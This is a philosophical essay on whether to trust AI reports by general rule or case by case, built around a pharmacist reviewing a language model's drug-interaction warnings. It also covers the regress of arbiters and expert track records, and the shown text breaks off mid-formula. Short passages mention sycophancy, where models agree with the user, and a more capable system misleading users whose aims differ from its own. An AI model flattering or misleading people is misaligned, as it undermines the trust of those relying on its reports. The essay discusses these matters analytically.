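# Trusting AI reports by general rule or case by case, and the regress of arbiters

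## What it means to defer to an AI system, by rule or case by case

AI systems now supply diagnoses, risk scores, legal summaries and research findings to people who often cannot verify them. These people can decide in advance which outputs to accept, or judge each one as it arrives. Philosophers have long debated a similar choice about human testimony, meaning what people learn from being told. Judging each output has its own difficulty, because the judge may also be wrong, and someone may then have to check the judge's decisions.

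A hospital pharmacist would face this choice if a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, read every patient's drug list and warned her of potentially harmful combinations. Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, tested something close to this as a benchmark, not as a live service. They gave ChatGPT-5 the drug lists of 101 intensive-care patients in a Turkish teaching hospital and asked it to report only major or contraindicated interactions. They compared its answers with those of UpToDate's interaction checker, a reference tool that applies fixed rules to a curated database. The model produced 726 warnings. UpToDate listed no interaction for 349 of them and put only 80 in its two most serious classes, D (consider changing the therapy) and X (avoid the combination).

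She cannot check 726 warnings for a single day's prescriptions. *Development, Validation, and Assessment of Clinical Impact of Real-time Alerts* found that pharmacists took an average of five minutes to deal with an alert about duplicate opioid orders when no action followed, and 21 minutes when they had to contact a prescriber or nurse. Interaction warnings may take more or less time, but at five minutes each, 726 would take about 60 hours. She also cannot sensibly switch the warnings off. In *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, a test with 91 prescribing-error scenarios, a pharmacist working with a language model was 1.5 times as accurate as a pharmacist alone on errors that could cause serious harm.

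Deference means adopting a source's judgement because the source made it, without settling the question oneself. A pharmacist defers to a model if she accepts its warning that two drugs clash because the model issued it. If she already knew that they clash, or works it out from their pharmacology, she agrees with the model without deferring to it. She also defers if she takes the lack of a warning as a sign of safety, as she might have with the 25 interactions that UpToDate placed in class D and ChatGPT-5 missed.

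She has two policies open to her. A general deference rule is a policy, fixed in advance, of accepting a source's reports throughout a stated domain, for instance "treat every warning about blood thinners as correct". Case-by-case assessment means deciding for each report, on evidence about that report, whether to accept it. Here the evidence might include the doses, the patient's kidney function and the entry in a reference tool. (Whether the model's judgement should replace her own reasons or only join them is a further dispute, about what philosophers call preemption.)

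"Accept" can mean believe or act on, and a person can do either without the other. Löschke (2025), in *Credible LLMs*, describes someone on a mountain who must get down before dark and has only an old rope. That person relies on the rope without being confident that it will hold. The pharmacist may hold back a dose because of a warning she thinks is probably false, since an hour's delay would do little harm and a real interaction could kill. She may also believe a warning and let the prescription stand, because the patient needs both drugs and the nurses can watch for trouble. An override, a decision to set aside a system's output in a particular case, is therefore poor evidence that anyone disbelieved the output. Löschke adds that a rope serves a plan the climber already has, whereas advice gives its recipient a new reason to act.

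### The range between a rule and a judgement

A rule with exceptions, such as "Accept every warning except those about skin creams", is still a rule, because a clerk could apply it without asking whether any particular warning is right. Case-by-case assessment can also follow criteria. A pharmacist who works through a checklist of dose, timing and kidney function is still assessing if she must then decide whether the warning is right for this patient. The two policies are the ends of a range, and an arrangement's place on it depends on whether someone must judge the individual report.

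Conventional alert software already covers most of that range. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a specialty hospital whose alerts came at three levels. Mandatory alerts stopped 3,321 of 3,427 prescriptions, or 96.91%. Warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders 0.99%. At the mandatory level, the hospital came close to a rule that prescribers defer to the alert in what they do, whatever they believe. The reminder level was nearly the reverse, since almost every prescription went through. Only the warnings produced the split one would expect if people were weighing each alert separately, though we can't tell from the figures how much weighing they did.

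A clinician may click on each alert separately without assessing it. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review of 23 studies, found that clinicians overrode between 56.3% and 95.6% of drug-interaction alerts, depending on the study, and that reviewers considered between 0% and 95% of those overrides appropriate. A clinician who dismisses alerts by habit is following her own general rule, even though the software records each dismissal as a separate decision.

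A rule can also decide which reports get judged individually. The pharmacist might check only the warnings that ChatGPT-5 labelled X and dismiss the rest. Counts published by Ceylan and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how this would work out. The model labelled 87 warnings X, which would take about seven hours to check at five minutes each, and UpToDate classed 30 of them as serious. UpToDate also classed 50 of the 639 warnings labelled D as serious. Warnings labelled X were therefore more likely to be serious (34% against 8%), but the policy would miss 50 of the 80 serious interactions, including nine combinations that UpToDate advises doctors to avoid altogether.

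All of this assumes that UpToDate correctly identifies which interactions are serious. Ceylan and colleagues call it a comparator, not a definitive standard. A pharmacist who checks the model's warning against UpToDate and treats the answer as final has assessed the model but deferred to UpToDate, which starts the regress of arbiters.

### Two views of human testimony

Reductionists think that a hearer needs positive reasons to trust a speaker. *The value of testimonial-based beliefs in the face of AI-generated quasi-testimony* (2024) defines the view as requiring that these reasons come from outside testimony, such as from perception or memory, and that the hearer have no evidence that the claim is false or improbable. Philosophers usually trace the view to David Hume, who held that people may rely on testimony because, and to the extent that, experience has shown them that it tends to be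 true. Elizabeth Fricker, a contemporary Oxford philosopher, sets a more local requirement, that the hearer monitor the particular speaker for signs of insincerity or incompetence.

Defenders of default trust, by contrast, hold that a hearer may accept what she is told unless she has a reason to doubt it. The position goes back to Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary and critic, and its modern defenders include C. A. J. Coady and Tyler Burge. Leefmann and Lesle, in *Knowledge from Scientific Expert Testimony without Epistemic Trust*, say its main argument starts from the premise that nobody could understand a speaker without a stable relation between the speaker's words and what they refer to. The hearer should still look out for evidence against the claim she accepts.

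Default trust favours a general deference rule with an exception for grounds of doubt, while Fricker's monitoring favours case-by-case assessment. Hume's view is harder to classify because experience can cover a whole class of reports. It then yields a track record, which is a source's past rate of correct judgements on questions whose answers became known. A reductionist could consistently adopt a deference rule based on a good track record, but she would refuse to adopt one before she had that evidence.

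Leefmann and Lesle think that default trust fails in the case that matters most here, when a non-expert listens to an expert. The non-expert knows too little to recognise a reason for doubt, so failing to find one doesn't justify her trust. They discuss Alvin Goldman's alternative, which is for novices to confirm expert claims after the fact. For example, anyone can watch for an eclipse that an astronomer predicted. Confirmation is harder in medicine, because a patient who recovers after treatment might have recovered anyway.

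This problem is worse for the pharmacist. If she stops a drug because of a warning and the patient stays well, she learns almost nothing about whether the warning was correct, because she cannot see what would have happened if the patient had kept taking it. She learns only a little more if the patient continues the drug and stays well, since a dangerous combination does not harm everyone who takes it. She therefore has to build a track record for interaction warnings mostly by comparing them with another source, and she needs some grounds for trusting that source.

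### What changes when the source is an AI system

The first difference between deferring to a colleague and deferring to an AI system is the volume of warnings. A colleague has to spend time on a prescription before warning the pharmacist about it, which limits how many warnings one colleague can raise. A model has no such limit. In the studies of drug interactions and safety signals that *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* reviewed, language models often had high sensitivity but low specificity, meaning that they missed few real problems but raised many false alarms, which adds work for whoever reviews the output. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) worry about the effects at scale, and list the loss of critical human review among the main risks of leaving the production of knowledge to AI.

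The reasoning behind an AI system's warning is also harder to examine. The pharmacist can ask a colleague how he knows something and question his answer. A model can generate an explanation on request, but that explanation is another output and may not describe the computation that produced the warning. The model may also change without notice. Ceylan and colleagues queried one product over two weeks and could not confirm that the same underlying model had answered throughout. A track record is less useful when nobody can tell whether it belongs to the system now in use.

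Reliability varies from task to task in ways that are hard to guess. Blotske, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models*, tested three models on 750 cases that clinical pharmacists had reviewed. GPT-4o-mini was right 86.6% of the time when it had to pick which of two candidate drugs interacted with a third. Its accuracy fell to 71.3% when it had to find the interacting pair in a list of four to six drugs. MedGemma-27B, a medical model, did worst of the three at judging the severity of an interaction between two drugs and best on the longer lists. The models were also unstable on the severity task, where the average share of correct answers over nine runs of each case was between 31% and 43%. A single rule for "drug interactions" would have lumped together tasks on which the same model performed very differently. Newer models have overtaken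 all three, so the percentages date quickly, but this difficulty in writing rules is more durable.

Developers train a model towards the answers that human raters prefer, and if raters like confident and fluent prose, the model will learn to produce it whether or not the content is correct. Confidence and fluency are credibility cues, features of a report that people take as signs that it is correct, and they are close to what Fricker's hearer monitors in a speaker. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traces the stock sentence in which chatbots deny being conscious to their training. The sentence was almost absent from the text that the models first learned from but common in the small set of example dialogues that developers used afterwards, and preference training then suppressed the alternatives. Her evidence concerns what models say about themselves, so it does not show that training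 distorts warnings about drugs, but it does show that the wording of an assured and uniform answer can come from a developer's choice of examples. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, adds sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the user, as a reason for care. A pharmacist who asks "this combination is fine, isn't it?" may already have influenced the reply. How often people catch errors despite such cues is an empirical question.

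### Whether AI output is testimony at all

Some philosophers would object to applying the theory of testimony to AI reports because, on the usual view, a chatbot meets none of the requirements for being a testifier. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, finds three such requirements behind the objection: a testifier must intend to tell someone something, others must be able to hold it to standards of rationality and responsibility, and it must be possible to trust it in the sense that allows for betrayal, as with a friend, rather than only rely on it, as with a bridge.

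Fricker (2023), in *Real and Fake Testimony*, calls the output of ChatGPT and of phone navigation voices fake testimony, because it mimics an act of communication that never took place. She does not conclude that people should disbelieve it. In earlier work that Freiman quotes, she held that a traveller who hears a recorded announcement at a railway station, and discovers that a machine is speaking, still has her basis for believing it.

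Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, take a stricter view. They follow the philosopher Robert Brandom, for whom asserting something means taking on a responsibility to defend it with reasons. They argue that machines cannot bear responsibility and so cannot assert, and that their outputs can justify belief only where some person accepts responsibility for them. This is plausible as an account of assertion but looks too strong as an account of evidence, since a nurse has good reason to believe the readings of a well-tested thermometer even though the thermometer cannot answer for them. Marchal and colleagues lean towards a similar view, that a system can yield justified outputs without understanding them, provided that it tracks the truth reliably.

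The practical question remains on any of these views. Bell, who presumes that present systems lack communicative intentions, notes that they raise almost the same questions as experts do: when to rely on one, and what to do when two disagree. To answer these questions, he proposes treating AI systems as if they were testifiers, without claiming that they are. If the pharmacist decides instead that her 726 warnings are instrument readings, she still needs a rule for accepting them or the time to judge each one. The philosophical classification may change who is responsible for a mistake. If Sparrow and Flenady are right, a hospital that orders its staff to accept the warnings has to take responsibility for all of them, including those that no pharmacist read.

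## The regress of arbiters: who judges the judge of credibility

The pharmacist who settles a model's warning by looking in UpToDate could go on to check UpToDate against the clinical studies behind its entry, and a colleague could then ask how she knows that the studies are sound. An arbiter is the person, institution, procedure or program that decides whether to accept a report. The regress of arbiters is the series that arises if every arbiter's verdict needs a further arbiter to assess it. Some people conclude that only a fixed authority, an arbiter named in advance for a whole class of cases, can end the series. Their argument runs as follows:

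1. People should accept a report only if it is credible.
2. An arbiter has to assess whether it is credible.
3. The arbiter's verdict is itself a report, so people should accept it only if it is credible too.
4. A further arbiter therefore has to assess that verdict, and so on without end.
5. Nobody can complete an endless series of assessments.
6. Hence people either accept nothing or accept some arbiter's verdict without assessing it.
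7. Hence they need a fixed authority, whose verdicts they accept without assessment in every case.

### From Sextus Empiricus to the courtroom

Most of this argument is ancient. Sextus Empiricus, in *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, a handbook of Greek scepticism from around 200 CE, describes five "modes", or patterns of argument, that lead people to suspend judgement. Three of them rule out ways a dispute might end. If every proof needs another proof, the argument has no starting point. If someone stops at an assumption, an opponent can assume the opposite with equal right. Sextus adds that if assuming a premise proved anything, people might as well assume the conclusion. If the proof relies on the claim in dispute, it is circular.

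In Book II he turns from proofs to people and asks who is to judge. One proposal is to follow the cleverest person. He replies that nobody can know who that is, since someone cleverer may come along later. Even if we could find the cleverest person, we would have reason to be wary, because very clever people can make false claims look true without the rest of us noticing. The same problem arises for anyone who relies on an AI system because it is more capable than they are, since the ability that makes it worth consulting could also make its mistakes harder to spot.

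Sextus Empiricus preferred to accept nothing, but he could still act. On his account, a sceptic follows appearances, bodily needs, local laws and customs, and the training of a craft without believing that any of them is correct. A sceptical pharmacist could follow her department's protocol for every warning without having an opinion about whether any warning was true. In practice she would be following a general rule of deference, though she could not claim to know that the rule was a good one.

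Hobbes (1651), in *Leviathan*, preferred to accept an arbiter. He observes that even skilled arithmeticians make mistakes, and that a sum does not become right because many people approve it. Two people who disagree about an account must therefore agree on an arbitrator and accept the decision, or they will either come to blows or leave the matter unsettled. He compares people who demand that "right reason" decide, but mean their own reason, to card players who want trumps to be whichever suit they hold most of. The arbitrator's job here is to end a quarrel, and nothing in the passage suggests that he is more likely than the parties to get the sum right. Hobbes later argues for a permanent judge of doctrines, the sovereign, but his reason is that disputes over doctrine endanger the peace.

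Learned Hand, an American lawyer who later became a federal judge, found the same difficulty in jury trials. In *Historical and Practical Considerations Regarding Expert Testimony* (1901), he pointed out that when two experts contradict each other, the jury has to choose between them, although the court needed experts only because jurors lack the knowledge to decide such questions. He proposed that a board of experts, or a single expert whom neither side had called, advise the jury on the general scientific truths that bore on the case. The legal philosopher Scott Brewer went further in *Scientific Expert Testimony and Intellectual Due Process* (1998). He argued that lay judges and jurors who choose between rival scientists by their credentials or manner choose arbitrarily, and that a legal system owes the parties something better. He preferred that one person have both the legal authority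 to decide and the scientific training to understand the evidence.

Hand's proposal for a board leaves open who should choose its members. Brewer's proposal for a judge trained in both law and science leaves less open, but someone still has to certify the training, and no judge can train in every science.

### Whether every case needs the same stopping point

Step 7 does not follow from step 6. By step 6, a person who accepts anything at all has a stopping point in each case, meaning an arbiter or test whose verdict she accepts without a further check. Step 7 requires the same stopping point in every case. If S(a, c) means "a is the stopping point in case c", the argument moves from ∀c ∃a S(a, c) to ∃a ∀c S(a, c), which is a quantifier-shift fallacy. The pharmacist might stop at UpToDate for one prescription, a blood test for another, and her own reading of a label for a third.

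She can also change what she checks. If she relies on UpToDate without question on Monday, she can still check its answers against a new clinical trial on Friday. The regress shows only that she takes something on trust each time, not that she always takes the same source on trust.

Defenders of default trust would object much earlier in the argument, because they hold that an arbiter's verdict, like any other report, stands until someone has a reason to doubt it. The regress is harder for reductionists, whose series of checks has to end in the hearer's own perception and memory.

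Someone who wants a fixed authority can also argue that it saves time, treats like cases alike, and settles quarrels. These may be good reasons, but they don't depend on the regress.

A parallel regress in ethics has the same gap. Tarsney (2019), in *Metanormative Regress*, considers someone unsure whether utilitarianism or Kant's ethics is true. She might adopt a second-order rule, such as "follow the theory you think most probable", but she can doubt that rule too, and any rule for choosing among such rules. Tarsney assumes that she is an idealised reasoner with unlimited powers of calculation, and that a norm applies to her only if she accepts it. He also assumes that whenever she has some credence in a rival norm that forbids what she means to do, she needs a higher norm to handle the doubt. Finally, he assumes that she ought to have some such doubt at every level, because certainty about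 these matters is hardly ever justified. She could then never rationally choose anything, which he takes to be absurd. He concludes that at least one norm binds her whatever she believes about it.

The claim that at least one principle binds everyone leaves open which one. Other philosophers use the same regress to argue that the true moral theory binds everyone, even people with good reasons to reject it. Tarsney instead picks the enkratic principle, roughly that people should do what they believe they have most reason to do. He argues for it separately, on the ground that rationality consists in coherence between a person's choices and her beliefs about reasons. In the version he works with, she weights the value each theory assigns to an option by how probable she thinks the theory is, then takes the option with the highest expected value. He admits that the principle cannot guide someone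 who doubts it, and that the regress threatens to return when she asks how one theory's units of value compare with another's.

Getting from the regress of arbiters to a particular authority takes a separate argument of this kind. The enkratic principle is also a poor model for a fixed authority, since it requires people to act on their own beliefs and does not specify a source to believe.

Two other ideas that Tarsney discusses apply better to arbiters. The first is that the higher levels might all agree. A pharmacist who is confident that every further reference would give the same answer has no practical reason to look. The second is the philosopher Andrew Sepielli's view that a leap of faith is less reckless the higher up the series it comes. On that view, a pharmacist who checks the model against a reference tool and then trusts the tool has done better than one who trusts the model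 outright. I expect this to hold for arbiters only if the later ones are reliable enough to correct the earlier ones, which a long chain of checks does not guarantee.

### Choosing a fixed authority is also a judgement

Catholics and Protestants argued over much the same question in the nineteenth century. In *An Essay on the Development of Christian Doctrine* (1845), John Henry Newman, an Anglican priest who became a Catholic that year, argued that a revelation meant for all ages needs an infallible interpreter, because people who interpret it for themselves disagree. George Salmon, a mathematician and Anglican theologian in Dublin, replied in *The Infallibility of the Church* (1888) that a person who submits to an infallible Church must first decide by his own private judgement that it is infallible. That person can therefore be no more confident in what the Church teaches on its authority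 than he is in that decision.

Newman answered part of this problem in *An Essay in Aid of a Grammar of Assent* (1870) by distinguishing certainty from infallibility. A man can be certain that two and two make four even if he often makes mistakes in long sums, so a fallible person might be rightly certain that he has found the right authority. But someone who judges a single report for himself may be rightly certain about that too, so the argument doesn't favour picking an authority over assessing each report. Both methods end with a judgement that nobody has checked for the person making it.

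This symmetry reply means that a fixed authority does not end the regress. Adopting one may still be a good idea, because one judgement may be much easier to get right than thousands. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pharmacist judges single warnings correctly 80% of the time. She could instead adopt one of two systems, one right 95% of the time and the other 60%. If she picks the better system with probability p, her expected accuracy is 0.95p + 0.60(1 − p). That exceeds 80% once p is above about 57%, so she needs to be only a little better than chance at choosing between them.

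The risks differ, though. About one warning in five goes wrong if she judges for herself, but two in five go wrong if she picks the worse system, and then she may never find out because she has stopped checking.

How bad it is to rely on a final authority depends on whether anyone checks its verdicts later. An authority is final if its verdict settles the case at hand, but someone can still audit it afterwards by comparing a sample of its verdicts with better evidence. A referee's decision stands for the match, but the league can later watch the recording and drop the referee. A hospital could likewise treat UpToDate as final for today's prescriptions and have a committee review a hundred of its answers every year.

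The committee may itself be unaudited, so the regress remains. Its audit can still be useful if the committee tends to make different mistakes from UpToDate, because it will then catch some of UpToDate's. The main drawback is that the audit comes too late for patients the hospital has already treated. The regress does not justify never auditing an authority. That would need a further argument, for instance that any available auditor would be worse than the authority.

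### Where a series of checks can stop

Every series of checks relies on somebody's eyes, memory and reasoning, because even a person who defers completely has to read the verdict and recognise its source. Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, argues that trust in one's own faculties is inescapable. Anyone who tests them has to use them, so the test is circular, and on her view a person's only sign that a belief is true is that it keeps surviving her own careful reflection. She argues that trusting oneself is a more rational response to this circularity than giving up, though she does not claim to have refuted the sceptic.

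From there she argues that if I trust my own faculties without independent proof, consistency requires me to give at least some weight to the beliefs of other people, who have faculties like mine. When I conscientiously judge that someone is more likely than I am to reach the truth, I should let that person's belief replace my own reasons. So Zagzebski agrees with Salmon that submission to an authority begins with one's own judgement, but she does not consider this an objection. One of her critics, John Cottingham, worries that the accidents of history that shape our moral views may also shape our choice of authorities. She grants that the danger is serious but replies that we have no better alternative than trusting the wisest among us and our ability to identify them. It is less clear how her argument extends to a language model, whose faculties may not be much like mine.

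Self-trust alone is of limited use to the pharmacist, since she can trust her eyes completely and still not know whether two drugs interact. She can learn more from observed outcomes. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen gives the example of a car that would not start until a mechanic worked on it. Its owner can count this in the mechanic's favour without knowing anything about engines. He also cannot follow what an aeronautical engineer says about a wing, but he knows that planes rarely crash, so he has reason to trust the discipline as a whole and therefore the licences it grants.

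When outsiders cannot interpret a field's results, they can sometimes check the results of another field that depends on it. Nuclear engineers rely on particle physics, and anyone can see that reactors work, which gives outsiders some reason to trust the physicists. Philosophers call this indirect calibration. Drug interactions are a mixed case, because a blood test may show that one drug has raised the level of another even when the patient's later health reveals little about the interaction.

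A cognitive island is a domain in which only an expert can recognise another expert. Nguyen suggests morality and aesthetics as likely examples. He thinks expert advice can still help novices in such domains, although some philosophers think it is useless because the novices who need it cannot find it. A person with fairly sound judgement can pick advisers who improve it. But someone with bad judgement will tend to pick bad advisers, who confirm his mistakes, even if he is neither lazy nor malicious. Nguyen calls the result a runaway echo chamber. This is a problem whether people trust AI reports case by case or by general rule, since on an island they would use the same faulty judgement to assess each report and to choose an authority.

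He also allows for near-islands, which he calls cognitive swamps, where tests exist but outsiders find them hard to apply. His example, from the philosopher Elijah Millgram, is high-end finance before the mortgage crash.

Many institutions end the regress by giving the final decision to a named office, such as a final court of appeal, Hand's board of experts or a hospital's drug committee. A standing rule can also end it, as when English courts presume that a computer was working properly. With a named office, people know in advance who will decide and whom to hold responsible. The verdicts become more accurate only if the officeholder has a way of finding out the truth that other people don't have.

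Agreement among several sources is another possible arbiter. Three checkers who are each right 80% of the time, and whose errors are independent, will reach a correct majority verdict about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896). If two of them copy the third, the majority is right only 80% of the time, and Hobbes's remark about the widely approved sum applies. Two reference tools that draw on the same case reports count for less than two separate sources, and so do two language models trained on much the same text. The pharmacist therefore has to judge how independent her sources are before she can say how much their agreement is worth.

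### Choosing between experts

Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use when two experts disagree: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, what people who can judge expertise say about them (including through degrees and licences), their interests and biases, and their track records.

Novices have difficulty using experts' arguments to judge their credibility. In Nguyen's example, two climatologists cite atmospheric studies and complex statistics against each other. A novice cannot assess the studies, and can only notice which climatologist has an answer to every objection. Having an answer is weak evidence of a person's credibility and probably weaker evidence of a language model's, because a model can produce a fluent answer to almost any objection.

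Counting how many experts agree raises the problem of independence again. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he tells them. Nguyen notes that other philosophers have challenged Goldman on numbers, and adds that the method presumes the novice already knows who the real experts are. Relying on degrees and licences only moves the regress on by one step, because the novice must then judge the people who awarded them. An expert's interests are easier for an outsider to assess, since anyone can ask who paid for a study, but an expert with nothing to gain can still be wrong.

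That leaves track records, which Goldman considers the most promising of the five. The usual worry is that novices cannot obtain them or cannot tell whether the past answers were right. Huang's *Track Records* uses a computer simulation to show that selecting experts by track record can go wrong even without these problems.

Her simulated scientists try to estimate how often a coin lands heads, choosing among 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Each tosses the coin once per round and updates her beliefs with some random error. A scientist's track record, which is public, is the average score of her past predictions. If she put the chance of heads at 0.3, she scores 0.91 when the coin lands tails and 0.51 when it lands heads. Each scientist averages the opinions of those with the best records and combines this average with her own evidence. The most selective scientists consult only the top 5%, and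 the least selective consult the top half. In a baseline version, they rank one another the same way but form their beliefs only from their own tosses.

Huang ran the models for 100 rounds and averaged the correlation between recognition and accuracy over 600 runs. The scientists who used one another's testimony ended up less accurate than those who ignored it, and the community became much worse at recognising its most accurate members. Her explanation is that some scientists have good records in the early rounds through luck, but they still attract followers, and their errors spread. By the time records become informative, the scientists' opinions are too similar for their records to differ much. If the true chance of heads is 0.7, for example, someone who believes 0.70 and someone who believes 0.72 will score almost the same.

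She tried two remedies. Accuracy improved greatly when the scientists waited until the 51st round to consult anyone, and a little when half of them chose their informants at random. Neither is easy to apply outside a simulation. Many fields do not produce fifty settled predictions in a reasonable time, and a scientist who picks informants at random has to listen to people she has reason to think are worse informants.

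This result may not extend far, since a similar model by Justin Bruner and Bennett Holman has a more encouraging outcome. Their scientists learn slowly whom to consult, see only the results of those they consulted, and can also learn how many people to trust. Eventually the reliable scientists study the world and the others listen to them. Huang thinks real science probably lies somewhere between the two models.

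Her model is also about a community whose members influence one another. A lone pharmacist who follows the source with the best record does not create the problem, but she inherits it if she trusts whichever experts her profession most admires. The model's point about early luck applies to the pharmacist directly. A source that is right 70% of the time will get at least nine of its first ten answers right about 15% of the time, so a few good days are weak evidence that a new AI system is reliable.

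### Whether a competent checker needs the report

Case-by-case assessment also faces a dilemma. An arbiter who knows enough to tell whether a report is correct could apparently have answered the question herself, so she does not need the report. If she knows too little to tell, as Hand's jurors did, her assessment is worthless.

The main reply to the regress is that checking an answer can be much easier than producing it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes a while by hand, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97. A car owner who could not have repaired the engine can still hear it start. A small program can check a mathematical proof that was very hard to find. A pharmacist may never have thought of an interaction between two drugs until she reads a warning about it, but she may then need only a few minutes to look up how the liver breaks them down and see that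 one blocks the removal of the other.

Partial knowledge is useful too. A clinician may be able to reject a warning because it gets the patient's kidney function wrong, even if she could not have named the drugs to worry about. People who could answer a question themselves still have reasons to want a report, since it may save them time or catch a mistake. Nguyen relies on this point when he argues that experts remain useful on cognitive islands, where only people with some expertise of their own can use them.

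The reply works less well for reports that nothing is wrong. A warning names two drugs, which she can look up. If the model gives no warning about a patient who takes ten drugs, she would have to examine 45 pairs to confirm that none is dangerous, which is the job she wanted the model to do. If she checked only a few, she could miss a dangerous one.

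## The proposal to defer to any system that knows better

A pharmacist who cannot check 45 pairs of drugs might wonder why she should check any, if the system does the job better. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, proposed a much broader rule of deference in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that greatly exceed people in almost every kind of thinking. His principle of epistemic deference starts from the claim that such a machine's beliefs would probably be more likely than ours to be true on most topics. He concludes that we should defer to its opinion "whenever feasible".

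Bostrom uses the principle to help choose the final goal such a machine should have. No ethical theory has the support of most philosophers, so most of them must be wrong, and a goal based on current moral convictions could make our mistakes permanent. He suggests that people specify an abstract standard and let the machine work out what meets it. One candidate, from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought things through. People would still have to choose the standard themselves.

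The principle is about deferring to a machine's beliefs, but people would have only its reports. A system that knew better than its users could mislead them if its aims differed from theirs, and much of Bostrom's book is about machines with unintended aims. Philosophers who write about deference to experts mostly assume that the expert is sincere, so their arguments apply only to a system that is honest as well as reliable.

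### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the idea behind such rules for political authority, and Zagzebski applied it to belief. In one of her examples, a driver stops at a red light because the law requires it. He may be in a hurry, and he may worry about a fine, but these considerations don't count towards his decision, even though he is still aware of them. On the preemption view, an expert's judgement has the same effect on a layperson's reasons for a belief. If the expert had reached the opposite conclusion, the layperson would have had the same kind of reason to believe that instead.

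Other defenders explain the effect differently. Arnon Keren argues that a person who trusts a speaker has a reason not to guard against the speaker being wrong. Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann argue that learning an expert's view gives a layperson grounds to doubt her own handling of the evidence, so her own reasons lose their force.

The rival total evidence view is that an expert's judgement is one more reason, perhaps a very strong one, to weigh with the others. Lackey defends this view in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* and compares experts to advisers. Suppose a system warns the pharmacist about combining two drugs that she remembers a patient taking together safely. If she treats the warning as preemptive, she sets the memory aside. On the total evidence view, she weighs the memory along with the warning, though one safe case should not count for much.

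### The track-record argument in numbers

In his main argument for preemption, Raz imagines someone who makes up her own mind and then gives the authority's opinion some extra weight. Sometimes this changes her answer, and she then does as well as the authority. When it doesn't, she keeps her own answer and is wrong more often than the authority. He argues that she can match the authority's record only by letting its judgement replace hers every time.

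Suppose that a system and a pharmacist each answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether two drugs interact. The system is right 90% of the time, the pharmacist is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. On average, their answers fall out like this:

| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist right | 630 | 70 |
| Pharmacist wrong | 270 | 30 |

They disagree on 340 questions, or 34%, and the system is right on 270 of these, or about 79%. If she always adopts its answer, she gets 900 right. If she keeps her own answer in a fraction f of the disagreements, picked at random, her accuracy is 0.90 − 0.20f. It falls to 80% if she keeps her answer in half of them, and back to 70% if she keeps it in all of them.

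People seem to make this mistake even in very simple tasks. Zagzebski cites experiments, which Lackey recounts, on predicting whether a green or a red light will flash. If green comes up 75% of the time, people tend to predict green about 75% of the time, so they are right only about 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). Rats always choose the more frequent colour and are right 75% of the time.

The pharmacist's errors may not be independent of the system's, but however the errors overlap, the system is still right in at least 75% of the disagreements. If she is wrong every time the system is wrong, they disagree on 200 questions and the system is right on all of them. If she is never wrong when the system is, they disagree on 400 and the system is right on 300.

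She can do better than the system if she can tell which disagreements she is likely to be right in. Suppose she keeps her own answer in only 40 of them, because she thinks the system misread a dose or a lab result, and is right in 28. She gains 28 correct answers, loses 12, and ends with 916. She beats the system whenever she is right in more than half of the disagreements she picks. That is hard, because she is right in only about a fifth of all their disagreements, and it gets harder as systems improve. Against a system that is right 99% of the time, she would disagree on about 304 questions and be right on seven.

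Keren suggests a different way to beat the expert's error rate, which is to suspend judgement when the two disagree. Here that would leave the pharmacist with 660 answers, about 95% of them correct, but no answer to the other 340 questions, most of which the system gets right. She has to release the drug or hold it back, so she can't leave a question open as a researcher may be able to.

Lackey has a simpler objection. Even if the pharmacist should always end up with the system's answer, it doesn't follow from the numbers that she must ignore her own reasons. She would have the same record if she weighed the system's answer together with her own reasons and found each time that it outweighed them.

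The pharmacist's confidence would be more accurate if she took account of her own view. If she ignores it, she should be 90% confident in every answer the system gives. If she uses it, she should be about 95% confident in the answers she agrees with and 79% confident in the others. The Brier score, a standard measure of inaccuracy, is the square of the gap between a person's degree of belief and the truth, counting truth as 1 and falsehood as 0. Her score averages 0.090 if she ignores her own view and about 0.084 if she uses it. Using it also helps her see which answers most deserve a second look.

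So the track-record argument supports adopting the answers of a more reliable system, but not preemption. Preemption may still suit people who weigh evidence badly. In another of Lackey's examples, someone knows that she is poor at recognising sexism and that her colleague is good at it. If she weighs the colleague's word against her own impressions, the weighing may itself be sexist, and she would do better to take the colleague's word.

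### Matching an expert's confidence

Some systems also attach a probability to their answers. Deferring to them can then mean adopting their credence, or degree of belief, as one's own. If S stands for the pharmacist's credences and A for the expert's, she fully defers on a claim p when

S(p | A(p) = x) = x.

When someone who defers to an expert learns that the expert's credence in p is x, her own credence in p becomes x too. Most people treat weather forecasts this way. Philosophers call such rules reflection principles.

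The rule fails for experts who doubt their own expertise. Suppose Alice wants to follow whichever of Bob and Carol is the real expert, and Bob is 80% confident that he is. If Alice supposes that Bob is the expert, the laws of probability require her credence that he is the expert to be 1. But if she matches all of Bob's credences on that supposition, it has to be 0.8, so she cannot match him on everything. It would be strange if people could defer only to experts with no self-doubt, since those are often the ones to worry about.

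Kevin Dorst, Ben Levinstein, Bernhard Salow, Brooke Husic and Branden Fitelson offer a weaker condition, Total Trust, in *Deference Done Better* (2021). Let X be any quantity whose value depends on how things turn out, and let t be any number. The pharmacist totally trusts the expert if, for every X and every t,

E_S[X | E_A[X] ≥ t] ≥ t.

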